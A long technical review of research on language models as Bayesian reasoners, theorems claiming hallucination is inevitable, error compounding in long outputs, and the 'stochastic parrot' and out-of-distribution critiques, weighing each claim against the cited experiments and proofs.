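Their main empirical example is a query language for cricket statistics, which Misra invented and which no model could have seen in training. They gave the open-weight model Llama 3 several questions in English, each with its translation. The probabilities of the correct query tokens rose with each example, and the model translated the last question with high confidence. When they replaced the one relevant example with an irrelevant one, the model translated "losing team" as a team that had lost the toss.

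On The a16z Show, Misra recalled some critics replying that anything can be called Bayesian. The criticism has merit, because any program that outputs next-token probabilities also assigns a probability to every complete text, so one can describe it as a Bayesian reasoner with a single hypothesis. Since this description fits every such program, it explains nothing about a particular one unless someone specifies the hypotheses and the prior in advance and then checks the program's predictions against them. Misra says this criticism led to the next set of experiments.

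### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks for which they can calculate the exact posterior predictive. They call these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the conditions are controlled, as in a wind tunnel. Each task has so many possible versions that a network cannot succeed by memorising them.

In one task, each sequence uses a new secret code that matches each of 20 symbols with a different symbol. Suppose the network has seen that C stands for M and H stands for B, and must now decode K. It can rule out M and B, and the other 18 symbols are equally likely. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible codes. Training takes 150,000 steps with 64 sequences each, so the network sees fewer than ten million codes, and a code in the test is almost certainly new to it.

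Before any pairs appear, the uncertainty is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. It falls to log₂ 19 = 4.25 bits after one pair and log₂ 18 = 4.17 bits after two. The paper's prose describes a drop of one bit per pair, which contradicts its own formula. The first drop is 0.07 bits, and the drops grow as fewer symbols remain possible. Only the last drop, from two possible symbols to one, is a whole bit.

A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. This error is about a twenty-fifth of the smallest drop in uncertainty, so the network reliably distinguishes 20 options from 19. A network that ruled out the wrong two symbols would be just as uncertain as one that ruled out the right two, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. The average divergence for new inputs was only about 0.001 bits.

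These results rule out memorisation, but the network does not need to consider quintillions of codes to produce them. It only has to exclude the symbols that have already appeared as answers and divide the probability equally among the rest. The researchers claim only that the network's outputs match those of Bayesian inference.

The second task is harder to reduce to a simple rule. A hidden process moves at random between five states, and each state produces one of five symbols with its own probabilities. The network first receives the probabilities for the moves and the symbols, then a run of symbols. After each symbol, the correct method, which statisticians call filtering, adjusts the probability of each state for a possible move, then increases the probabilities of states that are likely to produce the observed symbol. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an average error of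 0.000075 bits on runs of 20 symbols, the length used in training. On runs of 50, the error was 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times larger but still small. This suggests that the network learned an update it can repeat rather than a separate method for each position.

In a third task, which tests recall, the network reads 16 pairs of cues and targets, then has to give the target for one of the cues. In the fourth, it sees six noisy points from a linear function and has to predict another. The transformer's predictions in this task diverged from the exact ones by 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for a simple network without attention.

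The researchers compared four architectures on the first three tasks. Mamba and the LSTM both process text from left to right and compress it into a memory of fixed size. Mamba is the newer design, and its input has more control over what the memory keeps. The MLP has neither attention nor memory and receives all the earlier text as one block.

| Network | Secret code: error in bits | Hidden states: error in bits | Recall: correct answers |
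|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | About chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing Bayesian inference into three operations: collecting evidence about something fixed, updating beliefs about something that changes, and looking up an earlier item by its content. The LSTM learned only to collect evidence, Mamba also learned to update beliefs but was slower and less accurate at lookup, and the transformer learned all three.

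They present this as a "structural theorem" about the architectures, but the evidence consists of training runs, and training details clearly matter a great deal. The transformer in this comparison has an error of 0.049 bits on hidden states, about 650 times that of the other transformer trained on the same task, which is almost the same size. Mamba's lead on that task is therefore weak evidence that its architecture is better. The researchers accept that better initialisation could narrow the gaps.

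### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the secret-code task, every sequence follows the same kind of rule. The researchers limit their claim to filtering and elimination in such settings. They exclude general model selection, in which the reasoner must also work out what kind of rule applies. Dalal, Misra and Parekh tested this harder ability in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (July 2026).

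Suppose a sequence is equally likely to use an arbitrary one-to-one code on the numbers 0 to 15 or to shift every number by the same amount, wrapping around after 15. The first pair of a number and its encoding fits both hypotheses equally well. If the second pair shows the same shift, the probability of the shift rule rises from 50% to 94%, because that match was certain under the shift rule but had a 1 in 15 chance under an arbitrary code. A third matching pair, which would have a 1 in 14 chance under an arbitrary code, raises the probability to 99.5%. Bayesian inference automatically favours the narrower hypothesis here because the broader one spreads its probability over many more codes.

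A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to do this with an average error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million reached 0.005. When a pair contradicted the shift rule, the smaller model stopped following it in a single step. The researchers then gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence, with a key at the start that showed their order. This relabeling makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but the transformers failed completely, with an error of 1.28 bits at 2.8 million parameters and 1.17 bits at 316 million. A transformer could learn to read the key with perfect accuracy, but it was right only 18.6% of the time when it had to combine the key with addition.

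The networks did better on rules that need no arithmetic, such as a code that swaps symbols in pairs, so that if A stands for B then B stands for A. The transformer recognised these codes with an error of about 0.01 bits, even when the symbols changed meaning every time. But networks with 2.8 million and 25 million parameters both failed on rules of the form y = ax + b modulo 17, with errors of about 1.1 bits. The task there is to solve for a and b from two pairs of x and y and check the answer against a third. Dalal and colleagues describe this failure as a limit on what training found, not a proven limit of transformers. They did not try longer training or an easier starting curriculum on this task, although an easier start had sped up learning of the shift rule.

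They also tested five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on the codes that swap symbols in pairs. The models' probabilities moved in the right direction as evidence accumulated, but their errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits. This comparison is weak evidence about how well the models infer, because a perfect Bayesian reasoner with a different prior would also have given different probabilities. The prompt stated only that the function matched each number with a different number, not that half the functions swapped numbers in pairs.

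The wind tunnel experiments answer the objection that "Bayesian" is true but uninformative, because the experimenters control the prior and can test whether a network's predictions match the correct posterior. The LSTM's predictions about hidden states failed this test by 0.4 bits. The objection still has some force for models trained on the internet, because nobody can write down the correct prior or calculate the posterior for them. On The a16z Show, Misra reports that his group found the internal geometry of the small networks in larger open-weight models, in a messier form. This is a reason to think that the larger models use similar mechanisms, but it does not measure whether their predictions are correct.

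### Misra's manifold

Misra's argument about discovery relies on the idea of a manifold, a smooth surface inside a larger space. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, so two numbers are enough to give a ship's position. In Misra's picture, the world is very complex, people describe it with simpler concepts, and their writing reflects that simpler structure. A language model learns the structure from the writing and moves along it. "These models navigate, they do not create," Misra said on the a16z Podcast, adding that an artificial general intelligence would create new manifolds.

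Misra also uses this picture to explain chain of thought and hallucination. A specific prompt leaves few plausible continuations, which keeps the model on the manifold. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out a known procedure, has the same effect because each step makes the next one easy to predict. If the model leaves the manifold, it hallucinates, producing nonsense that sounds confident.

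Agarwal and colleagues found a literal manifold in the transformer trained on secret codes. Certain internal vectors lie along a smooth curve, ordered by how uncertain the network should be. But Misra's argument needs manifolds like "Newtonian physics", which is very different from a curve that tracks uncertainty about 20 symbols. No one has measured a manifold of that kind in a model, or given a test for whether a new idea lies on it.

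In conversation with Misra, Casado suggested that if nearly everyone has written X and a little evidence points to Y, a language model will always answer X. Misra agreed and added that the model would treat Y as an anomaly. This may well describe how a base model continues an ordinary text, because it predicts what people write. But Bayesian inference does not necessarily favor the answer with the most examples behind it. The transformer dropped the shift rule after a single contradictory pair, even though all the earlier pairs supported the rule. It could do this because its hypotheses included an alternative, the arbitrary code.

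Misra's main historical example has a similar structure. In 1887, Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found nothing. As Misra (2026), in *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, recounts, Lorentz and FitzGerald rescued the aether by proposing that moving objects contract by exactly the right amount. Einstein replaced the framework instead. A Bayesian reasoner that had both theories among its hypotheses could prefer Einstein's for its simplicity, much as the transformer preferred the shift rule. The open question is whether a model trained on older physics would have Einstein's theory among its hypotheses at all. (Einstein published the special theory, which explains this experiment, in 1905. A model trained on physics up to 1915 would have read about it, so Misra's test really concerns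 the general theory.)

### The digits of pi

Misra gives a deeper reason for the supposed limit, using two measures of information. Shannon entropy is the average surprise of the outcomes of a random source. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The digits of pi look random, and someone who knows only how often each digit occurs can do no better than guess, but a program of a few lines can generate them all. According to Misra, training with cross-entropy is tied to Shannon entropy rather than Kolmogorov complexity: "Deep learning learns the outputs. It does not learn the program."

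On the podcast, Misra called the Shannon entropy of pi's digits infinite, but entropy is a property of a source, not of a single string. A source that picks each digit at random has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits per digit, and only the total over endless digits is infinite. A source that always outputs the digits of pi has an entropy of zero, because its output is certain.

Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are more closely related than Misra's contrast suggests. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) compares the two theories. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an online notebook, includes a proof that the average Kolmogorov complexity of a source's outputs equals its Shannon entropy, apart from an additive constant. The two measures give different results when someone calculates the entropy of a string that has a short program as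 if its symbols were random.

The example of pi counts against Misra's conclusion. A model trained to predict the digits of pi has a cross-entropy of 3.32 bits per digit if it learns only their frequencies, and zero if it learns a procedure that calculates them. So training to minimize cross-entropy favors learning the procedure. Training may still fail to find it, as it failed with y = ax + b, or the network may be too shallow to run it in one pass, but cross-entropy does not cause these limits of learnability and expressivity.

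No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so it also sets a standard that nobody can fully meet. If such a program existed, one could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than the second program's own length. But the second program prints that string, so the string's complexity can't be greater than the program's length. Physicists look for short theories without knowing whether they have found the shortest, and a machine would have to do the same. Misra accepts that Kolmogorov complexity has largely remained a theoretical construct and uses it to indicate a direction for research.

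Misra thinks that progress in this direction requires models of cause and effect. Misra argues that people dodge a thrown pen by simulating its path, whereas deep learning only finds correlations. This argument again depends on which hypotheses a Bayesian predictor has, since one of them could be a program that simulates a flying pen. Misra also thinks that models need to keep learning after training because they now start each conversation afresh, which is true of most current systems.

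### A predictor that considers every program

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The predictor discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far and takes a weighted average of the predictions of the rest. This is the posterior predictive from the coin example, with programs in place of coins.

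Suppose a program for the digits of pi takes 200 characters, or 1,600 bits. Solomonoff's predictor gives this program a starting weight of 2^−1600. Because the program gets every digit right, the predictor's total surprise is at most 1,600 bits, however many digits it predicts. A predictor that gives every digit a probability of one tenth exceeds this total after 482 digits. Solomonoff's predictor is fully Bayesian and is scored by Shannon's measure of surprise, yet it learns the program.

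Solomonoff induction cannot be run, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. But a network might approximate it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) reports experiments that trained networks to predict the output of Turing machines that can run any program. By the theorem on cross-entropy, the best predictor for such data averages over the programs that could have produced it. The results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from this training, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) continues the work by studying how robust such predictors are. Both projects show that a Bayesian predictor need not be confined to familiar patterns, but neither shows that a network trained on human text acquires such a broad set of hypotheses.

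A limit on discovery must therefore come from which hypotheses a model can represent or learn. In the secret-code task, for example, an exact Bayesian reasoner that considers only one-to-one codes gives zero probability to any code that uses the same symbol twice, and no evidence can change that. If its prior gave such codes even a tiny probability, a few repeated symbols would be enough to make them highly probable.

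Language models do not have hard exclusions of this kind, at least in exact arithmetic, because their last step gives every token a probability above zero. A model trained on old physics would thus give a positive probability to every text, including a complete derivation of general relativity. That probability could be too small for anyone to find the derivation by drawing samples. For example, if each token of a 500-token derivation had a probability of 10%, the whole text would have a probability of 10^−500. So Misra's "never" would have to mean "with negligible probability". Whether the probability is negligible depends on what the model learns from the old texts and on how the system around it searches and checks its ideas. Misra's theorems do not estimate this probability.

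## Theorems on unavoidable error

Language models still produce plausible falsehoods, and several theorems seem to show that they always will. The theorems define an error in different ways, as a mismatch with a mathematical function, a statement that never occurs in some source of text, a string outside an unknown language, or a single wrong token in a long answer. Each theorem's implications for a chatbot depend largely on which definition it uses.

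### Diagonalisation

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that turns every input string into an output string. They assume that a function f gives the only correct output for each input, and they say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input. They prove that for every model there is a computable f for which it hallucinates.

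The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. List the models and the possible questions, then choose the correct answers to contradict one model at a time:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| "Correct" answer | no | no | yes |

Each model is wrong about the question in bold. The list of models can be infinite as long as a program can generate it. When answers can be any string, the correct answer to question n can be chosen to differ from the answers of all the first n models. Model 100, for example, then gets question 100 and every later question wrong.

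This proof uses no facts about the world, because f only has to disagree with the models. It applies to every computer program. For a pocket calculator, f could be ordinary arithmetic except that 2 + 2 = 5, and the calculator would "hallucinate" by answering 4. The proof shows only that no program matches every computable function. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate too, because the formal world in their proof is part of the real one, but it doesn't follow that a model must fail on questions that people ask.

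Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add the question of whether a given program eventually halts, which nobody designed to contradict a model. No program can answer it correctly in every case, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and obtain a program that is always right, which is impossible.

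Whether a program eventually stops is a natural question, but no model that always answers "yes" or "no" can be right about every program. A model that may also say "I don't know" can avoid error. It could run each program for a million steps, answer "yes" if the program stops, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never be wrong, but it would often be unhelpful.

Mohsin and colleagues also try to prove that every model on a list fails infinitely often, but because of a slip, their printed proof establishes only one failure per model. It matches input k with model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k. Xu and colleagues do prove that every model on the list fails infinitely often.

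Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal theorem and strengthen it by showing that a single set of correct answers can make every computable model fail. But they point out that an infinite set of failures can have a tiny probability. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question from number 21 onwards fails on infinitely many questions, but on only about one in a million of those that users ask.

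They prove that enough training data can make the probability of error as small as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are. The examples must have acceptable answers and come from the same distribution as the users' questions. Their proof uses a program that stores every training question and its answer in a table and returns a blank for anything else. With enough examples, nearly every question a user asks is already in the table.

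The amount of data needed can be impractically large. An alphabet of 27 characters has more than 10^28 strings of length 20, and Suzuki and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better than memorising in the worst case. Their theorem therefore offers no practical way to build a reliable chatbot, but it does show that diagonalisation can't explain why a model makes frequent mistakes, so the cause must be the data or the algorithm.

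### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) estimate how often a base model can be expected to produce falsehoods. They consider facts that no rule can predict, such as birthdays, and assume that the training data contains no mistakes and that the model is calibrated. Calibration roughly means that statements the model gives a certain probability appear with that probability in real text. Minimizing cross-entropy pushes a base model towards calibration.

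Suppose the data contains 10,000 birthday records, and 2,000 of them are about people who appear only once. A record removed at random has a 20% chance of being about someone the other records don't mention. The removed record is much like a new one, so about 20% of new records should be about people missing from the data. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

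A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to people who are not in its training data. It has no information about their birthdays, so it spreads this probability over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong for each person. About 20% of the birthdays it generates will therefore be false. These errors concern the missing people, and the model could still have memorised all 2,000 birthdays that appeared once in its training data.

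Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. In the birthday example, s is 0.2 and E is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. With 10,000 training examples, however, the third term is 0.90, which makes the right-hand side negative, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

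If the share of single occurrences stayed at 20%, the bound would become useful only above about 330,000 records. With 100 million records, the third term falls to 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must have an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most about 20% in this case, so nobody could prove a much higher bound. The 20% figure for the smaller dataset is a sensible estimate but not a guarantee.

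The inequality allows a model to avoid errors if the last term, δ, is large enough. The answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E make up some share of its output and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between these two shares. Suppose every training record states a date, but the model says "I don't know" about everyone it hasn't seen. It makes no errors about these people, but δ is about 0.2 because "I don't know" never appears in the training text. The inequality then allows an error rate of zero.

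Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate is a system that looks up answers in a question-and-answer database, does calculations with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

They derive the birthday bound from a more general result, that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose there are V valid statements and F false ones. Anyone can turn a language model into a classifier by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/F. The test for this classifier is an equal mixture of real text and random false statements. Then

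error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/F − δ.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake the classifier can make. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/F. The statement makes up 1/(2F) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the classification errors.

The classifier can also reject valid statements. If the ones it rejects make up 20% of real text, 20% of a calibrated model's output must fall below the threshold. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/F, so together they account for at most V/F of the output, and the rest of the 20% is false.

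The bound doesn't explain hallucinations about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala point out that most article titles appear in many places, yet language models were notorious for inventing references. Those errors must have had another cause, such as the network storing titles less reliably than a database would.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucination if the model still makes new statements. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, and more training data alone doesn't prevent this.

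The theorem's crucial assumption is that, given the data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It also assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, so almost any new statement is false. These assumptions fit the birthdays of strangers but not arithmetic, since a model that has learned addition can correctly add numbers it has never seen together. The theorem also uses "true" in a special sense, so that if a model is trained on Wikipedia, any statement Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination, even a correct one. The theorem is best read as a result about models that can't tell truth from falsehood beyond their data.

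### Why guessing pays

Further training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong.

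Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts L points for a wrong one. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the break-even point is 75%, so a guess at 80% confidence earns 0.2 points on average and a guess at 70% loses 0.2.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of scoring on four leading models from 2025. The models answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a safeguard, in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The table shows average scores without and then with the safeguard.

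| Model | Standard accuracy | Penalty of 1, stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors for every model, but it also lowered every accuracy score. A company would therefore reject it if it chose models by accuracy, but adopt it if it used the stated penalty. Telling the models about the penalty also helped by itself. GPT-5 scored only 0.05 when the researchers applied the same penalty without mentioning it.

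The models were still overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. It doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in current models comes from such scores. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

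### Language generation in the limit

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, using a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary secretly chooses a language, here meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known and possibly infinite list. It reveals the language's strings one at a time and must eventually reveal each of them. After every string, the algorithm outputs one of its own, without being told whether it is right. The algorithm wins if, from some point on, every output is a string in the language that the adversary hasn't yet revealed.

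In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the algorithm must instead name the language, which is often impossible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show why with an example that uses integers in place of strings. In a simplified version, the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each n, the set of integers from −n upwards.

The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "0 and up". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm guesses "−1 and up", and so on. If the algorithm ever fails to make the expected guess, the adversary keeps counting upwards forever, and that guess would have been correct. If the algorithm always makes the expected guess, the adversary eventually reveals every integer, and the algorithm is wrong infinitely often.

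In this example, the algorithm can easily generate a new member without identifying the correct candidate. It can output a number larger than any it has been given, since that number belongs to every candidate.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can win the generation game for every countable list of languages. In outline, the algorithm goes down the list and keeps a language only if it fits all the strings so far and lies inside every earlier language that fits them. If an earlier language doesn't contain all of the true one, the adversary eventually reveals a string that rules it out. Once all such languages are ruled out, the true language is among those kept, and every language kept after it lies inside it. The algorithm can therefore safely generate from the last language it has kept. The full proof also deals with the fact that a program can't always check whether one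 infinite language lies inside another.

This is compatible with the diagonal theorem because Xu and colleagues require the single correct answer to every question, whereas this algorithm can choose any valid string. The result also shows how much Das and Srivastava's assumption matters. In the integer example, unseen numbers are not equally likely to be valid, because large ones always are.

Avoiding errors limits the variety of an algorithm's output. An algorithm that only outputs ever larger numbers will never produce a new negative one, even if the language contains every negative number. To include negative numbers without risking errors, it would have to determine how far down the language goes, which is the identification problem again. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this loss of variety to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. According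 to Kalai and colleagues, later work proved that for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either make errors or miss part of the valid range.

Two papers from 2026 make this trade-off more precise. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* allows errors to continue forever and measures precision, roughly the share of outputs that are valid, and recall, roughly the share of the language that the outputs cover. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* proves that for every level of coverage and every error rate, some list of languages allows that combination but nothing stricter. No single trade-off between errors and coverage therefore holds for all lists. It remains unclear when allowing more errors makes greater coverage possible.

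*Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) notes that an algorithm that wins "from some point on" can still make its last mistake infeasibly late, and studies algorithms that must work in polynomial time. But if the list is finite, with s candidates, an algorithm by Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold makes at most log₂ s mistakes, rounded up, or at most 20 for a million candidates.

### Compounding errors

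Yann LeCun has argued that models that write one token at a time are doomed to make errors in long outputs. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the probability that every token is correct is about 37% for 1,000 tokens (0.999^1000) and about 0.005% for 10,000.

The calculation assumes that every token has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that one wrong token ruins the answer. The last assumption matters most. Suppose a model makes a new mistake at 0.1% of tokens but has a 5% chance of fixing an existing mistake at each later token. In the long run, its work is free of uncorrected mistakes 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or 98%, of the time. Under LeCun's formula, nearly every long transcript would still count as a failure, because it contains a mistake somewhere, even if the model later fixed it.

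*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that adding tokens never brings a faulty text closer to a correct one. This is reasonable if the output must match a reference text token by token, but it fails if only the final answer counts, because a model can write that an earlier step was wrong and redo that step.

Longer outputs can even be more reliable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted reliably. It wrote far more tokens, but each step was much easier.

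*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) challenges the assumption that every token is equally risky. It distinguishes a few key tokens, where a mistake is more likely, from the rest, which the context almost determines. Uneven risk alone doesn't raise the chance of an error-free text. If 50 of 1,000 tokens have an error rate of 2% and the rest are always right, that chance is 36%, about the same as if every token had an error rate of 0.1%. The chance falls more slowly with length if longer texts contain relatively fewer key tokens. With 100 key tokens in 10,000, it is 13%, compared with 0.005% if every token had an error rate of 0.1%.

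Dependence between errors can also raise the error rate. In a simple model from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), each mistake stays in the context and makes later ones more likely. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% of its value at each step, it reaches 14% by step 500. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper doesn't fit its model to data.

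Next-token training doesn't make error compounding inevitable either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports that training with cross-entropy can avoid it entirely if some setting of the weights matches the true distribution. If no setting does, avoiding it is still possible in principle, but efficient algorithms can improve on ordinary training only up to a limit.

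As of late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task needs 100,000 tokens, an uncorrected error rate of 0.1% per token would put the chance of success below 10^−43. To succeed half the time without correcting anything, an agent could make only about one error per 144,000 tokens. Agents don't need to be that accurate, because they can run their code, read the error messages and try again. LeCun's formula is a better guide to irreversible actions, such as sending a payment. An agent that takes 1,000 such actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake, gets all of them right only 37% of the time.

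## The argument that models only mimic patterns

Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus distrust even a language model's correct answers, because a system could produce them without understanding the question or knowing a general method. People often summarise this view by saying that language models only mimic patterns. That summary combines several claims, some much easier to test than others.

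### Learning meaning from text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no system can learn meaning from form alone. They define form as the observable part of language, such as letters or sounds, and meaning as the link between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, the paper grew out of a long Twitter dispute in 2018 and won a prize at a leading conference.

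In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is very good at finding statistical patterns but has never seen anything on land. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place.

The octopus can handle small talk. If the islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply with praise, because praise has followed similar messages. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks the octopus how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and has no similar conversation to draw on, so it can't help.

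Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that the internet is full of text about bears and sticks, so a chatbot is not in the octopus's position. But a defender who says this concedes that text can be enough for useful answers about the physical world, and can no longer use the argument to predict which questions a model should fail.

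Another of their examples is a system that reads huge numbers of Java programs but never their inputs or outputs, and then has to run one. Real code contains some of the missing information, because programmers write assertions, which are lines stating that two expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied an idealised learner that can ask whether two expressions are equal in a given context. They prove that if each expression has the same value in every context, the learner can work out which expressions share a meaning. They also prove that if values can depend on context, as with "x" in a program or "she" in English, there are classes of languages for which no program can work this out. This is a worst-case result about exact success on every language in a class, so it doesn't show how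 much of English a learner would miss.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) apply the argument to the large models of the time, such as BERT and GPT-3. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how those forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". They argue that the text seems coherent because readers supply the coherence. People interpret language by guessing what a speaker believes and wants, and do so automatically, even when there is no speaker.

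Most of the paper concerns the resulting harms, such as biased text that nobody is accountable for. Its evidence about whether models understand language comes from tests that contain accidental cues to the right answer. Suppose the right option in a multiple-choice test usually contains the word "not". A model can then score well by picking options with "not", and its score collapses when researchers rewrite the test to remove the cue. Such a collapse shows that the model used a shortcut on that test, but it is weaker evidence about later models and other tests.

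The paper also argues that a model can't have communicative intent because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This describes a base model, but training with human ratings or a verifier adds information that isn't in the text, such as whether a program ran. Whether that information amounts to meaning depends on how meaning is defined, but the premise that the model was trained only on form no longer holds.

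In 2026, Mitchell, Bender and Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, mostly stress how people interpret the machines. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, writes that people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that fluent models are intelligent, "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that billionaires use such talk to argue that they should control the technology. None of these claims rules out that a model can solve a given problem.

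### Beyond the training distribution

Marcus argues more specifically that neural networks generalise well to cases like those in their training data, but that their generalisations tend to break down outside that range. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in Communications of the ACM, he traces this argument to 1998.

In an early experiment, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. The network copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones. For 1011, it would answer 1010. In such a simple network, each output digit has its own weights, and the weights for the last digit had been trained only to produce a 0. The training examples fit the rule people prefer, "copy every digit", and the rule the network's design favoured, "copy all but the last digit, then write 0", equally well.

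Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, made the same point about a model with two billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. The model got 85% of five-digit multiplications right and did worse on longer ones, whereas a calculator is always right because it follows an algorithm. He concluded that a pure language model never learns such an algorithm, though a hybrid might work.

Marcus now regards the industry's direction as "absolute vindication". In a May post, Marcus (2026) points out that AI companies have surrounded their models with harnesses (software that manages a model's work) and neurosymbolic tools, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs. This makes his claim about pure language models hard to test on commercial products, because a product's success may be due to the tools.

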